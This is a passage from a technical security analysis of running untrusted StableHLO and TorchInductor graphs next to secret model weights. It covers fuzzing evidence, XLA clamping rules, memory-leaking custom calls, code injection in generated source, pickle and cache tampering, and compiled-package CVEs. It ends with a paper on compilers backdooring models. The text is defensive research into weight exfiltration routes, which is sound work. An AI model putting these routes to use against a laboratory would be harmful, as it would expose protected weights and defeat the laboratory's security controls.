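When two fuzzers search the same code, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m are in both sets, then the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

The studies by Christou and Qin and colleagues report enough detail to do this for crashes. They used the research tools DocTer, PathFinder, ACETest and TitanFuzz for comparison.

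| Tools | Framework | Kernels or interfaces | First tool | Second tool | Both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IvySyn, DocTer | TensorFlow | 125 | 19 | 16 | 9 | 34 | 8 |
| IvySyn, DocTer | PyTorch | 105 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| FlashFuzz, PathFinder | TensorFlow | 478 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| FlashFuzz, ACETest | TensorFlow | 519 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 10 |
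| FlashFuzz, TitanFuzz | TensorFlow | 643 | 25 | 13 | 1 | 325 | 288 |

The last row is very uncertain, because one more shared crash would have halved the estimate. In PyTorch, FlashFuzz found 17 crashes and TitanFuzz found one, with none in common, so the formula gives no upper limit.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Fuzzers tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Tools that try very different inputs overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither tool could trigger. The table covers crashes, and only a fifth of the crashes in IvySyn's results were dangerous memory errors. Still, every row suggests that some flaws remained after both tools finished.

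Fuzzing results suggest that the frameworks have improved. IvySyn fuzzed each kernel for at most 20 minutes and reproduced crashes in about 12% of them. FlashFuzz spent eight hours on each interface of much newer versions and found about two new bugs per 100 interfaces, even counting those that were only differences between CPU and GPU. The frameworks' developers had fixed hundreds of flaws in the meantime, so some of this drop is probably real.

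But the two tools looked for different things. Tensors with random dimension sizes caused 46 of IvySyn's 135 reproduced crashes, the most of any type of input. FlashFuzz limits each dimension to 15 elements by default, so it wouldn't have built the 40,000-row input that exposed the overflow in PyTorch's transposed convolution.

### Why a clean run proves little

Li and colleagues tested the same version of PyTorch with GPU-Fuzz and an older fuzzer, NNSmith, in four-hour runs. NNSmith tried about 19,000 cases per run and found almost 300 problems, nearly all of them wrong numerical results and none of them memory errors. GPU-Fuzz found about 26 memory errors per run, though this probably counts some flaws more than once. An engineer who used only NNSmith could have wrongly concluded that PyTorch's memory handling was sound.

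Zhang and colleagues also ran TitanFuzz on PyTorch 2.6 and made sure its targets included the functions in which TransFuzz had found bugs. TransFuzz had found 25 crashes there, and TitanFuzz found none.

Even a fast fuzzer covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In one comparison, FlashFuzz ran for ten minutes on each of 469 PyTorch interfaces and generated 244 million inputs, or about 520,000 per interface. At that rate, an eight-hour run on one interface would try about 25 million. If a flaw appears only when one 32-bit setting has one particular value, choosing values at random gives that run about a 0.6% chance of hitting it. Recording which branches the code takes doesn't help much if the flaw is a multiplication that overflows without changing which branches are taken.

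Many flaws are much easier to hit than that, which is why fuzzers find so many. As developers fix the easy ones, a larger share of the remaining flaws will need rare values to trigger them. A state-level attacker can read the source code to find which values a kernel handles badly, and so doesn't have to guess them.

These fuzzers also mostly test one operation at a time, so they can miss flaws that appear only after earlier operations have arranged memory in a certain way.

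A laboratory can improve its chances by accepting fewer kinds of input. Suppose its executor permits 100 operations, three data types and 50 combinations of shapes for each operation. Engineers could run all 15,000 cases under several memory checkers after each software update. There would still be too many possible tensor values to test them all, but in most arithmetic operations the values don't affect which addresses a kernel uses. Engineers could then concentrate on operations such as INDEX, where the values do affect the addresses.

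## XLA and its fixed set of operations

For lookups such as INDEX, XLA's input language, StableHLO, always defines the result, even when the position is out of range. Safety therefore doesn't depend on each kernel's author remembering a check, as it does with the kernels described so far. StableHLO has roughly a hundred operations, compared with 1,083 persistent interfaces in TensorFlow 2.15.0. Frameworks express everything else as combinations of these operations, and XLA generates new machine code for each combination.

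TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX (Google's Python framework for numerical computing, which relies on XLA) can all produce StableHLO. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* lists the permitted inputs of each operation and gives a formula for its result. In simplified notation, the toy model looks like this:

```
h = dot_general(x, W)      (2), (2, 3) -> (3)
y = add(h, b)              (3), (3)    -> (3)
r = dynamic_slice(y, i)    (3)         -> (1)
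```

The right-hand column gives the shapes of the input and output tensors. The graph's author writes these shapes into the graph, although the compiler could infer nearly all of the output shapes itself. XLA therefore has to check them before it reserves any memory.

### From StableHLO to a running program

XLA first checks each operation against its constraints. In a matrix multiplication, the dimensions that are multiplied together must have the same size, so the 2 in x has to match the 2 in W. An ordinary slice has its start and end fixed in the graph, and both must lie within the array. XLA then converts the graph into its internal form, HLO, as OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology* explains.

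OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes the remaining stages, mainly for GPUs. A long series of optimisation passes divides the graph between processors, simplifies it and sets each tensor's layout in memory. A tensor of shape (10, 20, 30), for example, might be stored as 20 blocks of 10 rows. If a later pass calculated addresses for the usual 10 blocks of 20 rows, they would be wrong.

XLA next replaces some operations with calls to Nvidia's libraries and merges others into single kernels. It often has several candidate kernels for the same step and normally times them on the GPU to choose the fastest. Code generated from a hostile graph can therefore run before XLA finishes compiling.

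After ordering the operations, XLA plans the memory. It places intermediate results in slices of one large buffer and reuses a slice once no later operation uses its contents. If XLA kept the toy model's three steps separate, h and y would need 12 bytes each and r would need 4. The addition could write y over h, one element at a time, so the plan would need 16 bytes instead of 28 (ignoring padding). Reuse saves a great deal of memory in a large model, but if XLA reused a slice too early, one result would overwrite another that was still needed.

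Finally, XLA generates the machine code and a list of "thunks", each of which is one unit of work, such as starting a kernel or calling a library. At run time, XLA reserves memory according to the plan and goes through the list, giving each thunk the addresses it needs.

| Stage | What XLA does | What later stages assume |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks types, shapes and settings | The stated shapes are correct |
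| Optimisation | Rewrites and merges operations | The new graph still keeps every index in range |
| Memory planning | Gives each result a slice of a buffer | Slices are large enough, and results still in use don't overlap |
| Code generation | Produces kernels with LLVM or Triton | LLVM, Triton and the GPU's assembler translate correctly |
| Library calls | Passes matrices to cuBLAS or cuDNN | The closed libraries stay inside their arrays |
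| Execution | Reserves memory and runs the thunks | The code and the memory plan match |

A TensorFlow kernel should check its own inputs, but a kernel that XLA generates usually doesn't check shapes, because the compiler has already fixed them. Skipping these checks makes the kernel faster, but it also means that nothing at run time catches an earlier mistake.

### What happens to a bad index

A dynamic slice copies part of an array, starting at a position that the graph calculates while running. StableHLO adjusts the start with this rule:

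start = clamp(0, start, operand size − slice size)

clamp(low, v, high) means min(max(v, low), high), which moves v to the nearest value in the permitted range. Suppose a graph takes a slice of 4 elements from a 10-element array, starting at position 9. The slice would need positions 9 to 12, but the highest permitted start is 10 − 4 = 6, so XLA moves the start to 6 and returns the elements at positions 6 to 9. A start of −3 becomes 0. In the toy model, y has three elements and the slice has one, so i = 1,000,000 becomes 2 and the graph returns 5.

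The operation that overwrites part of an array, dynamic_update_slice, uses the same rule, with the size of the new data in place of the slice size.

Language models mostly look up tokens with gather, which copies many slices at once, starting at the positions in a list. It moves each starting position into range in the same way. Scatter writes many values at once or combines them with existing ones, and it skips any write that falls outside the array. OpenXLA's examples give both operations row 9 of an array with three rows. Gather returns data from the last row, and scatter skips that write.

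Under these rules, the out-of-bounds write in TensorFlow's RaggedBincount would not have corrupted memory. A StableHLO graph would have to do the counting with more basic operations, most naturally a scatter, which would skip the write to row −1 and leave the count wrong.

Frameworks can add their own rules to XLA's. JAX's CLIP mode moves out-of-range positions into range, and its FILL_OR_DROP mode returns a filler value for a read or drops a write. A hostile author who writes StableHLO directly can leave these rules out, so a laboratory can rely only on the ones XLA applies.

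The main disadvantage is that XLA doesn't report out-of-range indices. A researcher who uses one by mistake gets a plausible wrong answer, and a laboratory gets no warning that someone is trying them deliberately. To log such attempts, its engineers would have to add their own bounds check before each lookup.

### Why fixed shapes help

The clamp works only if the slice is no larger than the array. With a slice of 12 elements and an array of 10, the upper limit would be 10 − 12 = −2. Clamp would then return −2 for any start, and the read would begin two elements before the start of the array. StableHLO prevents this by requiring the slice to fit. XLA can check that once, before running anything, because both sizes are written in the graph.

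Fixed shapes also make it easier to guard against the overflows that caused so many TensorFlow crashes. The executor can multiply each tensor's dimensions safely during verification and reject the graph if the product is too large. The generated kernels then use sizes already known to be valid. In a kernel library, hundreds of functions must each do similar calculations, often from values that arrive at run time.

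A small operation set also makes the index code easier to maintain. If XLA handled a scatter incorrectly, one correction to the compiler would fix every graph compiled afterwards, whereas TensorFlow's developers had to search many kernels for copies of a mistake. But a mistake in XLA's scatter affects every graph that uses it, including those of models the laboratory considers safe.

If a researcher changes the length of a text from 500 tokens to 501, XLA normally has to spend time compiling the graph again. People avoid this by padding inputs to a few standard sizes.

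### Settings and sizes that the author controls

StableHLO doesn't guarantee memory safety in general. According to its specification, integer overflows and out-of-bounds accesses can still occur at run time. The outcome depends on the compiler when the specification gives no explicit rule.

The graph's author can set `indices_are_sorted` to promise that the positions in a gather or scatter are in order, and `unique_indices` to promise that no two writes in a scatter go to the same place. If either promise is false, the behaviour is undefined. A compiler could use the second promise to leave out the precautions that stop two GPU threads from updating the same number at once. A false promise would then likely produce a wrong number, but the specification doesn't limit the damage to that. An executor can avoid this risk by setting both to false, with some loss of speed.

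Dynamic shapes are a larger gap. A StableHLO graph can have a question mark in place of a dimension's size, which is then known only at run time. Suppose a graph adds two lists of unknown length, and one turns out to have 3 elements and the other 1,000. The shapes have to match, but StableHLO has no operation that can check this at run time, and OpenXLA makes the program that produced the graph responsible for ensuring it. A kernel that took its length from the longer list would read 997 elements past the end of the shorter one.

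The same problem affects dynamic_gather, a version of gather whose slice sizes are ordinary run-time values. A hostile graph could specify a slice larger than the array and defeat the clamp. A laboratory can avoid both problems by rejecting any graph that contains a question mark or a dynamic operation whose sizes are set at run time. It can still allow dynamic slices, because only their starting positions vary.

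Some operations, such as sort, also accept small functions written by the graph's author. Sort needs a comparison function that decides which of two values comes first. XLA checks that this function has the right types, but an attacker could write one that puts a before b and also b before a. C++'s standard sorting function can run past the end of its array when given such a comparison. GPU sorting methods often avoid this by using a fixed sequence of comparisons. Reviewers would need to check how XLA sorts on each kind of processor, or the executor could permit only "less than" and "greater than".

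The operation set isn't quite closed in practice either. OpenXLA acknowledges that real StableHLO programs sometimes contain operations and settings that the specification doesn't define, such as instructions for splitting a tensor across processors. Its developers plan to add these settings to the language or forbid them, and are removing some old operations. A laboratory shouldn't wait for them to finish, since its own parser can reject anything that isn't on the list.

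### Custom calls and host callbacks

A custom call lets a StableHLO graph call a native function. The graph specifies the function's name and some settings, and XLA calls the function if the executor has registered one by that name. The index rules don't apply inside the function. A hostile graph can't supply its own machine code this way, but it can call any registered function with arguments that the function's author never expected.

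On GPUs, XLA defines three custom calls for managing memory. CreateBuffer creates a buffer without setting its contents, Pin creates one from an existing tensor, and Unpin releases a buffer and returns its contents. By this description, a graph could create a buffer, unpin it immediately, and receive whatever an earlier calculation had left in that memory, which might be part of another researcher's results or a copy of some weights. The attacker wouldn't need a bug, because both calls would be doing what the specification describes.

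A laboratory could ban custom calls from incoming graphs, and XLA could still add its own library calls during optimisation. Under the ban, researchers would lose some matrix decompositions and hand-written kernels, such as those that speed up attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other. The laboratory could then allow the most useful ones by name, after reviewing each as carefully as it would a TensorFlow kernel.

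Graphs can also exchange data with the host, the computer that controls the GPU. Some frameworks offer host callbacks, which pause a calculation to run a function on the CPU, often written in Python. As with TensorFlow's Python functions, the graph doesn't contain the function's code, so an attacker can't use callbacks if the executor registers none.

StableHLO has other routes to the host that don't need a callback. An infeed reads data from outside the graph, an outfeed writes data out, and send can transfer tensors to the host or another processor. The implementation determines what an infeed or outfeed connects to. An executor should reject all of these operations, because they would let results bypass the code that limits how many bytes a graph may return.

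A large model can't easily avoid communication between processors, because its weights are spread over many of them. But XLA can insert the necessary transfers when it divides the graph, so the model's author doesn't need to request them.

### Errors inside XLA

The rules protect the weights only if XLA implements them correctly. Positions can have various integer types, including signed 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Suppose an array has 1,000 elements, the slice has 4, and XLA's code calculates the upper limit in the same 8-bit type as the position. The correct limit is 996, but its lowest 8 bits represent −28. The clamp would then move every start to −28, so the safety check itself would cause an out-of-bounds read. This example is hypothetical, but it resembles the 32-bit overflow that GPU-Fuzz found in PyTorch's transposed convolution.

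An optimisation pass could also remove a correct clamp. Compilers delete checks that their analysis marks as unnecessary, so a pass that misclassified a position as always in range would leave the lookup unprotected. Such miscompilations are hard to notice because the original graph looks safe and most tests use valid positions, which the clamp leaves unchanged.

The rules also don't constrain the closed-source libraries. XLA checks that the shapes in a matrix multiplication agree before it calls cuBLAS, but relies on cuBLAS to read and write only within the two input arrays and the output array.

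### Seven advisories that mention XLA

TensorFlow's developers published 432 numbered advisories, seven of which have XLA in the title. The faults could be in XLA or in the bridge, the part of TensorFlow that translates TensorFlow's operations for XLA. A laboratory that accepts StableHLO directly can leave out the bridge, along with any faults in it.

| Advisory | Function or operation | Effect | Location of the fault |
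|---|---|---|---|
| TFSA-2022-059 | BuildXlaCompilationCache | Null pointer | Bridge |
| TFSA-2023-005 | ParallelConcat | Null pointer | Probably the bridge |
| TFSA-2023-007 | Bincount | Invalid memory access | Probably the bridge |
| TFSA-2023-009 | RandomShuffle | Null pointer | Probably the bridge |
| TFSA-2023-011 and 013 | TensorListSplit | Division by zero | Probably the bridge |
| TFSA-2023-019 | AvgPoolGrad | Division by zero | Probably the bridge |

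The location is certain only for BuildXlaCompilationCache. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-23595* reproduces the faulty line, which reads the list of permitted GPUs from TensorFlow's configuration. By default, TensorFlow permits every GPU and that configuration doesn't exist, so the program follows a null pointer and crashes. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-23595* (2022) places the line in xla_platform_info.cc, in TensorFlow's own compilation folder. An ordinary user could trigger the crash without a hostile graph. TensorFlow's developers fixed the bug in version 2.8.0, and OSV's *CVE-2022-23595* (2022) rates it 5.3 out of 10 because it can only interrupt service.

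The other six advisories concern five TensorFlow operations that don't exist in StableHLO, so the bridge has to build each one from simpler parts. One is AvgPoolGrad, which computes gradients for a pooling operation. Division by zero in pooling usually comes from a window or stride of size zero. StableHLO requires both to be positive in its comparable operation, so the missing check was most likely in the code that accepted TensorFlow's settings, though the advisory titles don't rule out a fault in XLA itself. The Bincount advisory is the most worrying of the six because its title mentions a segmentation fault.

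Only seven of the 432 advisories mention XLA, probably more because few people looked for flaws in it than because of the quality of its code. One of the 170 advisories from 2022 mentions it, compared with six of the 20 from 2023, and a single researcher at Qihoo 360, r3pwnx, reported all six.

### "Should be safe"

TensorFlow's security policy offers more assurance about XLA than about TensorFlow's own graphs. It says that compiling models through the entry points recommended in the XLA and JAX documentation "should be safe", but that some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools aren't designed for untrusted data.

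This is useful to a laboratory because the developers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it affects a use they describe as safe. They would presumably treat it as a security problem if a hostile model could take over XLA during compilation through a recommended entry point, unlike most kernel flaws.

But the sentence concerns compiling a model, not running the compiled result next to secret weights. The recommended entry points also start from a function in TensorFlow or JAX, whereas a laboratory's executor would receive finished StableHLO from a stranger and pass it to XLA at a lower level. The policy may not even apply to XLA, because it covers the TensorFlow organisation's repositories and XLA now belongs to the separate OpenXLA project. A laboratory would need to ask OpenXLA's developers whether they accept reports about hostile StableHLO.

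The warning about tools is easier to act on, since engineers can leave the tools out of an executor's build. They should also turn off XLA's option for saving intermediate graphs to files. If the weights were compiled into the graph as constants rather than supplied separately, those files would contain copies of them. Compiled programs often keep the optimised graph for debugging, so they can be as sensitive as the weights.

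### LLVM doesn't promise to withstand hostile input

XLA leaves the last step of code generation to other compilers, which *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) describes as normal for compilers of this kind. XLA's CPU and GPU back ends both use LLVM, according to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*. So when XLA compiles inside the executor, LLVM runs in the same process as the weights.

LLVM's developers have never offered it as a barrier against attackers. LLVM's security policy, as included in AMD's GPU software documentation, lists no part of the project as security-sensitive, though it encourages people to report problems they think are security-sensitive. It warns that a malicious C or Rust file can make LLVM run arbitrary code. In another notice, the developers say they don't consider many of LLVM's tools hardened against malicious input and don't always treat crashes or reads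 past the end of a buffer as vulnerabilities.

The older policy explicitly excludes only "language front-ends", the parts that read C or Rust, and XLA doesn't use those parts. A revision proposed in July 2025 also explicitly excludes the optimisers and code generators, even when LLVM is used as a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which produces code immediately before running it. XLA usually uses LLVM this way. The revision recommends an external sandbox for untrusted input.

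An Intel engineer in LLVM's security group, Huhn (2025), in *[llvm] Improve description of what is considered a security issue (PR #147035)*, commented on that text, pointing out that developers can't ensure that their users will set up a sandbox. Huhn suggested going further and advising anyone working in a particularly security-sensitive setting to avoid JIT compilation whenever possible. A program that guards model weights from a state clearly fits that description.

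This view dates back to at least 2019. Northover (2019), in *[llvm-dev] [RFC] LLVM Security Group and Process*, quotes another developer, James Y Knight, who thought it unreasonable for anyone's security to depend on LLVM handling untrusted input safely.

XLA generates LLVM's input from a limited set of operations, and the attacker doesn't write that input directly, so many of the malformed programs that could break LLVM will never reach it. But the attacker can combine those operations in any order, with unusual data types and tens of thousands of steps, and can search offline for a combination that triggers a known LLVM bug.

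The 2025 proposal would let LLVM's security group treat a compiler error as sensitive if it made the compiled program significantly easier to exploit. An LLVM bug that removed XLA's clamps would have a good chance of qualifying, but a bug that let a hostile graph take over LLVM would not.

### The searches that are still missing

There is little recent evidence about XLA's memory safety. The fuzzing groups described earlier mainly tested the frameworks' ordinary kernels and Nvidia's software. Cano and colleagues searched XLA mainly for wrong numerical results. The TensorFlow operation that gave random results after compilation, reported in September 2025, may involve XLA, TensorFlow's usual compiler. Random results can mean that a kernel is reading memory it shouldn't, though they often have a harmless cause.

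XLA is easier to test for such errors than a kernel library because StableHLO specifies the exact result for every out-of-range index. A laboratory could generate small graphs covering every permitted index operation, data type and combination of shapes, and supply indices such as −1, the array's exact size and the largest possible integer. If engineers filled the surrounding memory with a marker value, a stray read would usually produce a visibly wrong result, even on a GPU where it causes no crash. Changes to the markers would reveal stray writes.

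Testing each operation alone wouldn't be enough, however, because XLA merges neighbouring operations and may generate different code for the same gather in a different graph. Engineers would have to test each gather in many graphs and repeat the tests whenever XLA or LLVM changed. They could cover the few hundred patterns that researchers use most, but an attacker can submit a pattern that nobody has compiled before.

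## TorchInductor and code generated from a graph

TorchInductor also generates new kernels for each graph, but as source text. Some of this text is Python, which the executor runs directly, and the rest is Triton or C++, which other compilers turn into machine code. An attacker who writes the graph influences all of this text.

### From Python to generated source

A researcher normally starts by calling `torch.compile` on a Python function. A component called TorchDynamo follows the function's instructions and records the tensor operations as a graph. Because this needs the researcher's Python code, a laboratory has to run this step on the research machine and send only the graph.

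PyTorch then breaks complicated operations into simpler ones, a step called decomposition. For example, dropout, which sets random elements to zero during training, becomes a random draw, a comparison and a multiplication. TorchInductor describes most of these simpler operations as loops over the elements of their results, decides which loops to merge and in what order to run them, and writes the code.

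According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the code TorchInductor generates has two main parts, the kernels and a wrapper. The kernels are in Triton for GPUs or C++ for CPUs. The wrapper, normally in Python, allocates memory and calls the kernels in order. Triton compiles its kernels with LLVM and, on Nvidia hardware, the ptxas assembler. An ordinary C++ compiler builds the CPU kernels.

| Step | Code that runs | What the graph's author influences |
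|---|---|---|
| Capture | The researcher's Python code | Everything, so it must stay outside the executor |
| Decomposition | PyTorch's Python code | Operations and their settings |
| Scheduling and fusion | PyTorch's Python code | Which operations end up in the same kernel |
| Writing the text | PyTorch's Python code | Sizes, constants, data types and sometimes names |
| Outside compilation | Triton, LLVM and ptxas, or a C++ compiler | The structure and numbers of the program they read |
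| Caching and loading | Python and the operating system's loader | The wrapper and machine code that will run beside the weights |

Merging can change which memory a lookup reads. In the toy model, TorchInductor could merge the addition with the lookup, so that one kernel adds h[i] to b[i] and never creates y. The graph uses the position i to index y, an intermediate result, but the kernel would use it to index b, a tensor of weights.

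### When text becomes an instruction

A program that pastes names into source text is open to code injection. Suppose a generator writes `print("NAME")` and replaces NAME with a name from the graph. If an attacker uses the name `x"); steal() #`, the text becomes `print("x"); steal() #")`, and Python runs the attacker's function.

TorchInductor mostly avoids this by generating its own names, such as `in_ptr0` and `tmp0`. But a mistake would be serious, because some of the generated text runs as unrestricted Python code. In version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *triton_heuristics.py* creates the function that starts each kernel by inserting argument names into a template and passing the result to `exec`, which runs text as Python code.

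The generator also writes constants into the source code. The generated wrapper in one of PyTorch's tutorials imports `nanj`, a complex "not a number" value, presumably so that Python can read that constant if it appears in the code. The number-only message format described earlier removes most of the risk, provided the parser also checks that every constant is a number.

Researchers can also write their own Triton kernels and include them in a PyTorch program. An executor must refuse these kernels because Triton lets their author calculate memory addresses directly, so an attacker could read nearby weights without exploiting any flaw.

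PyTorch can compile kernels in separate worker processes to save time. According to comments in PyTorch's code, the main process reads the workers' results with pickle. Keeping the weights only in the main process would not protect them from an attacker who took over a worker, perhaps through a flaw in LLVM, because the attacker could send back a pickle that runs code in the main process.

PyTorch caches compiled graphs locally by default, according to an unofficial copy of its settings from May 2026. Anyone who can write to that cache can replace a kernel that the executor will later run. PyTorch's developers warn in their security policy that their build system's shared cache is open to tampering, and they don't use shared caching for official releases. An executor could likewise skip the cache and compile every graph afresh, though repeated experiments would take longer.

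### The check before a lookup

The documentation of Torch-Spyre's *Indirect Access (Gather)*, from a project that adapts PyTorch to IBM's Spyre chips, explains how TorchInductor handles a lookup. The kernel first loads the position from one tensor and then uses it to find an element in another. PyTorch's *Add device_asserts before indirect loads and stores* describes a change that put a check between the two steps. For a lookup x[y], where x has shape (3, 2, 4), the generated Triton code looks like this, slightly simplified:

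```
tmp0 = tl.load(in_ptr0 + x1, xmask)
tl.device_assert((0 <= tmp0) & (tmp0 < 3) | ~xmask)
tmp1 = tl.load(in_ptr1 + x0 + 8*tmp0, xmask)
```

The first line loads a position from y. The second stops the program unless the position is 0, 1 or 2. The third multiplies the position by 8, because each of the three blocks in x holds 2 × 4 numbers, and loads element x0 of the chosen block. A GPU often starts more threads than there are elements to process, and `xmask` marks the threads that have an element. The others skip both the loads and the check.

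TorchInductor writes a similar check before a store. It used to omit the check when the compiler had removed the lookup as unnecessary, so an invalid index could go unnoticed. PyTorch's *[inductor] Generate indirect_indexing checks even if optimized out* describes the change that fixed this.

In production, the check is normally active on Nvidia GPUs but not on AMD GPUs. Triton's documentation says that `device_assert` has no effect unless debugging is on. PyTorch 2.6.0 turns on Triton's debugging setting by default for Nvidia GPUs. It leaves the setting off for AMD GPUs because, according to PyTorch's *[ROCM] Do not send "debug"=True down to triton.compile*, AMD's version of Triton didn't support the assertion at the time. An unofficial copy of PyTorch's code from July 2026 has the same defaults.

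On an AMD GPU, the second line of the fragment does nothing, so a lookup at position 1,000,000 reads whatever is 8 million elements further on. A laboratory that uses AMD hardware would have to add its own check to every lookup, for instance by moving positions into range as XLA does.

When the check fails on an Nvidia GPU, someone usually has to restart the process before it can use the GPU again. For a large model, restarting means reloading all the weights and interrupting everyone who shares the executor. But the failure is visible, whereas XLA would have returned a plausible number and continued running. TorchInductor therefore gives the laboratory a much better chance of noticing an attempted attack.

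The check covers the position but not the arithmetic that turns it into an address. Suppose x has 400 million blocks of 8 numbers and the kernel calculates addresses with 32-bit integers. Position 300 million passes the check, but 8 × 300 million is 2.4 billion, more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so the address is wrong. TorchInductor is supposed to use 64-bit integers for a tensor this large, and the kernel depends on it doing so. Triton can check for overflow, but PyTorch turns those checks off.

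### Guards on sizes

The 3 in the assertion is also only as reliable as the size it came from. When `torch.compile` generates code for particular sizes, it records those sizes as guards, conditions that must hold before PyTorch reuses the code. If a later input has a different size, the guard fails and PyTorch recompiles the function.

TorchInductor can use dynamic shapes to avoid recompiling for every new text length. The kernel then receives the size when it runs, and the fragment's check compares the position with that variable instead of 3. The 8 becomes a product of two other sizes. An error in passing the sizes now affects both the check and the address.

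The May 2026 copy of the settings also turns on size assertions, which make the wrapper check that tensors have the expected dimensions. It includes an option to skip the guards on dynamic shapes when loading from the cache. That option is off by default and has "unsafe" in its name, but an engineer who wants faster loading could still turn it on without thinking about hostile inputs.

Ahead-of-time compilation gives weaker protection. In AOTInductor, the version of TorchInductor that produces packages for use in C++ programs, checking inputs against the guards is a debugging option. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Debugging Guide* (2025) recommends turning it on when the GPU reports an illegal memory access. Without the check, a package compiled for one input size could read past the end of a smaller input.

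The guide calls dynamic shapes "historically a source of many" illegal memory accesses. It also singles out custom operations, especially those in C++ that use dynamic shapes. This is useful evidence because it comes from people who debug the compiler and see these errors in ordinary work, without an attacker looking for rare sizes.

PyTorch's memory allocator can hide stray memory accesses. It reserves larger blocks of GPU memory than it immediately needs and hands out pieces later, so a stray access often lands inside a block the process already owns. Engineers can turn off this allocation method during tests to make stray accesses more likely to cause a visible fault.

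### Falling back to hand-written kernels

When TorchInductor has no suitable way to generate a kernel for an operation, the wrapper calls one from ATen, PyTorch's library of mostly hand-written C++ and GPU routines. Even an ordinary matrix multiplication can use an ATen kernel. With tuning on, TorchInductor compares versions from ATen, Triton and C++ and keeps the fastest.

PyTorch also times several variants of many Triton kernels. It runs them on the real tensors and normally copies only the tensors that the kernel will change. A variant with a wrong address calculation can therefore read memory next to the weights, or overwrite the weights, even if PyTorch then discards that variant for being too slow.

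The generated assertions don't protect calls to ATen, so each hand-written kernel has to check its own inputs, and some do. In *Random CUDA error*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user describes a program that failed every three to five days because ATen's scatter and gather kernel received an out-of-range index. The program apparently wasn't malicious, so a laboratory couldn't treat every failed check as an attack.

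Other hand-written functions also lacked necessary checks. In `_remove_batch_dim`, for example, fuzzing found an out-of-bounds write at a position the caller could choose. An executor built on TorchInductor therefore has to trust both the code generator and the older kernels. Its engineers could reduce the number of kernels they have to trust by rejecting any generated wrapper that calls a routine outside a short, reviewed list. They would have to check the wrappers after compilation, because the graph alone doesn't show which operations TorchInductor will hand to ATen.

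### Compiled packages are programs

An AOTInductor package can contain a shared library, a file of machine code that a running program loads into its own memory. The library can run code as soon as it loads, before anyone calls the model. It has the same access as the rest of the process, so in an executor it can read every weight. Checking the graph that supposedly produced the library doesn't help, since nothing in the file proves that the machine code came from that graph.

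A laboratory should therefore refuse a compiled package from a researcher, as it would any unknown program. Even a package that the laboratory compiled and signed itself contains code generated from the attacker's graph.

Debian's list of PyTorch flaws, in a copy from 4 December 2026, has five new entries about loading exported or compiled models:

| Flaw | Component | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
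| CVE-2026-136426 | PT2 file parsing | Code injection |
| CVE-2026-136427 | AOTIModelPackageLoader | Command injection |
| CVE-2026-136428 | `load_compiled_function` | Unsafe deserialisation |
| CVE-2026-136429 | PT2 file parsing | Exposed dangerous method |
| CVE-2026-136430 | AOTIModelPackageLoader | Directory traversal |

Debian marks all five as unfixed in every release on the list. Command injection usually means that text from a file becomes part of a command the machine runs. Directory traversal lets a file name point outside the folder the program is supposed to use. An attacker who can get the executor to load a shared library needs neither. The flaws matter more to a laboratory that believes it has made packages safe, for example by removing the library and keeping only the graph.

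### Flaws in the compiler

Debian's list also includes seven flaws from 2025 that concern compiled models. Only one is plainly a memory error.

| Flaw | Type | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55558 | Memory error | A buffer overflow with a particular combination of operations |
| CVE-2025-55557 | Crash | A Python name error |
| CVE-2025-55560 | Crash | A denial of service with a particular combination of operations |
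| CVE-2025-46149 | Crash | A failed assertion in the Fold operation |
| CVE-2025-46150 | Wrong result | Inconsistent output from FractionalMaxPool2d, a pooling operation |
| CVE-2025-46152 | Wrong result | Incorrect output when shifting the bits of a number |
| CVE-2025-46153 | Wrong result | A faulty decomposition of a random draw |

Debian marks all seven as fixed in its newer releases. The name error is harmless to the weights, but it probably means the generator wrote faulty code, since Python raises this error when code uses an undefined name. Errors can also enter before TorchInductor writes any code, as the faulty decomposition shows.

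Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matter. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-200* (2025) rates the pooling flaw 5.3 out of 10. That score is based on a small leak of confidential data and no effect on data integrity, which seems backwards for an operation that returns the wrong numbers. A laboratory would do better to read each fix and check whether the error could change a memory address.

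The list is much shorter than TensorFlow's, but that is weak evidence that the code is safer, because PyTorch's developers count fewer kinds of bugs as vulnerabilities than TensorFlow's once did.

### "PyTorch models are programs"

That phrase comes from the security policy in PyTorch 2.6.0. PyTorch's developers consider running an untrusted model equivalent to running untrusted code, and advise using a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. They don't count any of the risks in that part of the policy as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. They still ask for reports of anything that looks like one, but a laboratory can't assume that they will treat a flaw as urgent if only a hostile graph can trigger it.

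PyTorch's developers also tell users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model, even inside a sandbox. An executor for secret weights has to break this rule. TensorFlow's developers say that compiling with XLA "should be safe", but PyTorch's policy contains no similar assurance about `torch.compile`.

The policy also warns about PyTorch's features for distributed computing, which matter for models too large for one machine. These features send messages without encryption, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking who sent it. Anyone who can reach that network can run code on the machines. An attacker who takes over the process that holds one part of the weights can probably take over the processes that hold the other parts.

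### A harmless model that changes when compiled

A compiler can also alter a model without any memory error. Computers round most fractions, so the order of a calculation can affect the last digits. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give the example of a small model that calculates

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.

Apache TVM, an open-source graph compiler, shortened this formula to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but in Python's usual 64-bit arithmetic with x = 1, the original gives 0.30000000000000004. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.3 first, as a compiler might, gives 0.3.

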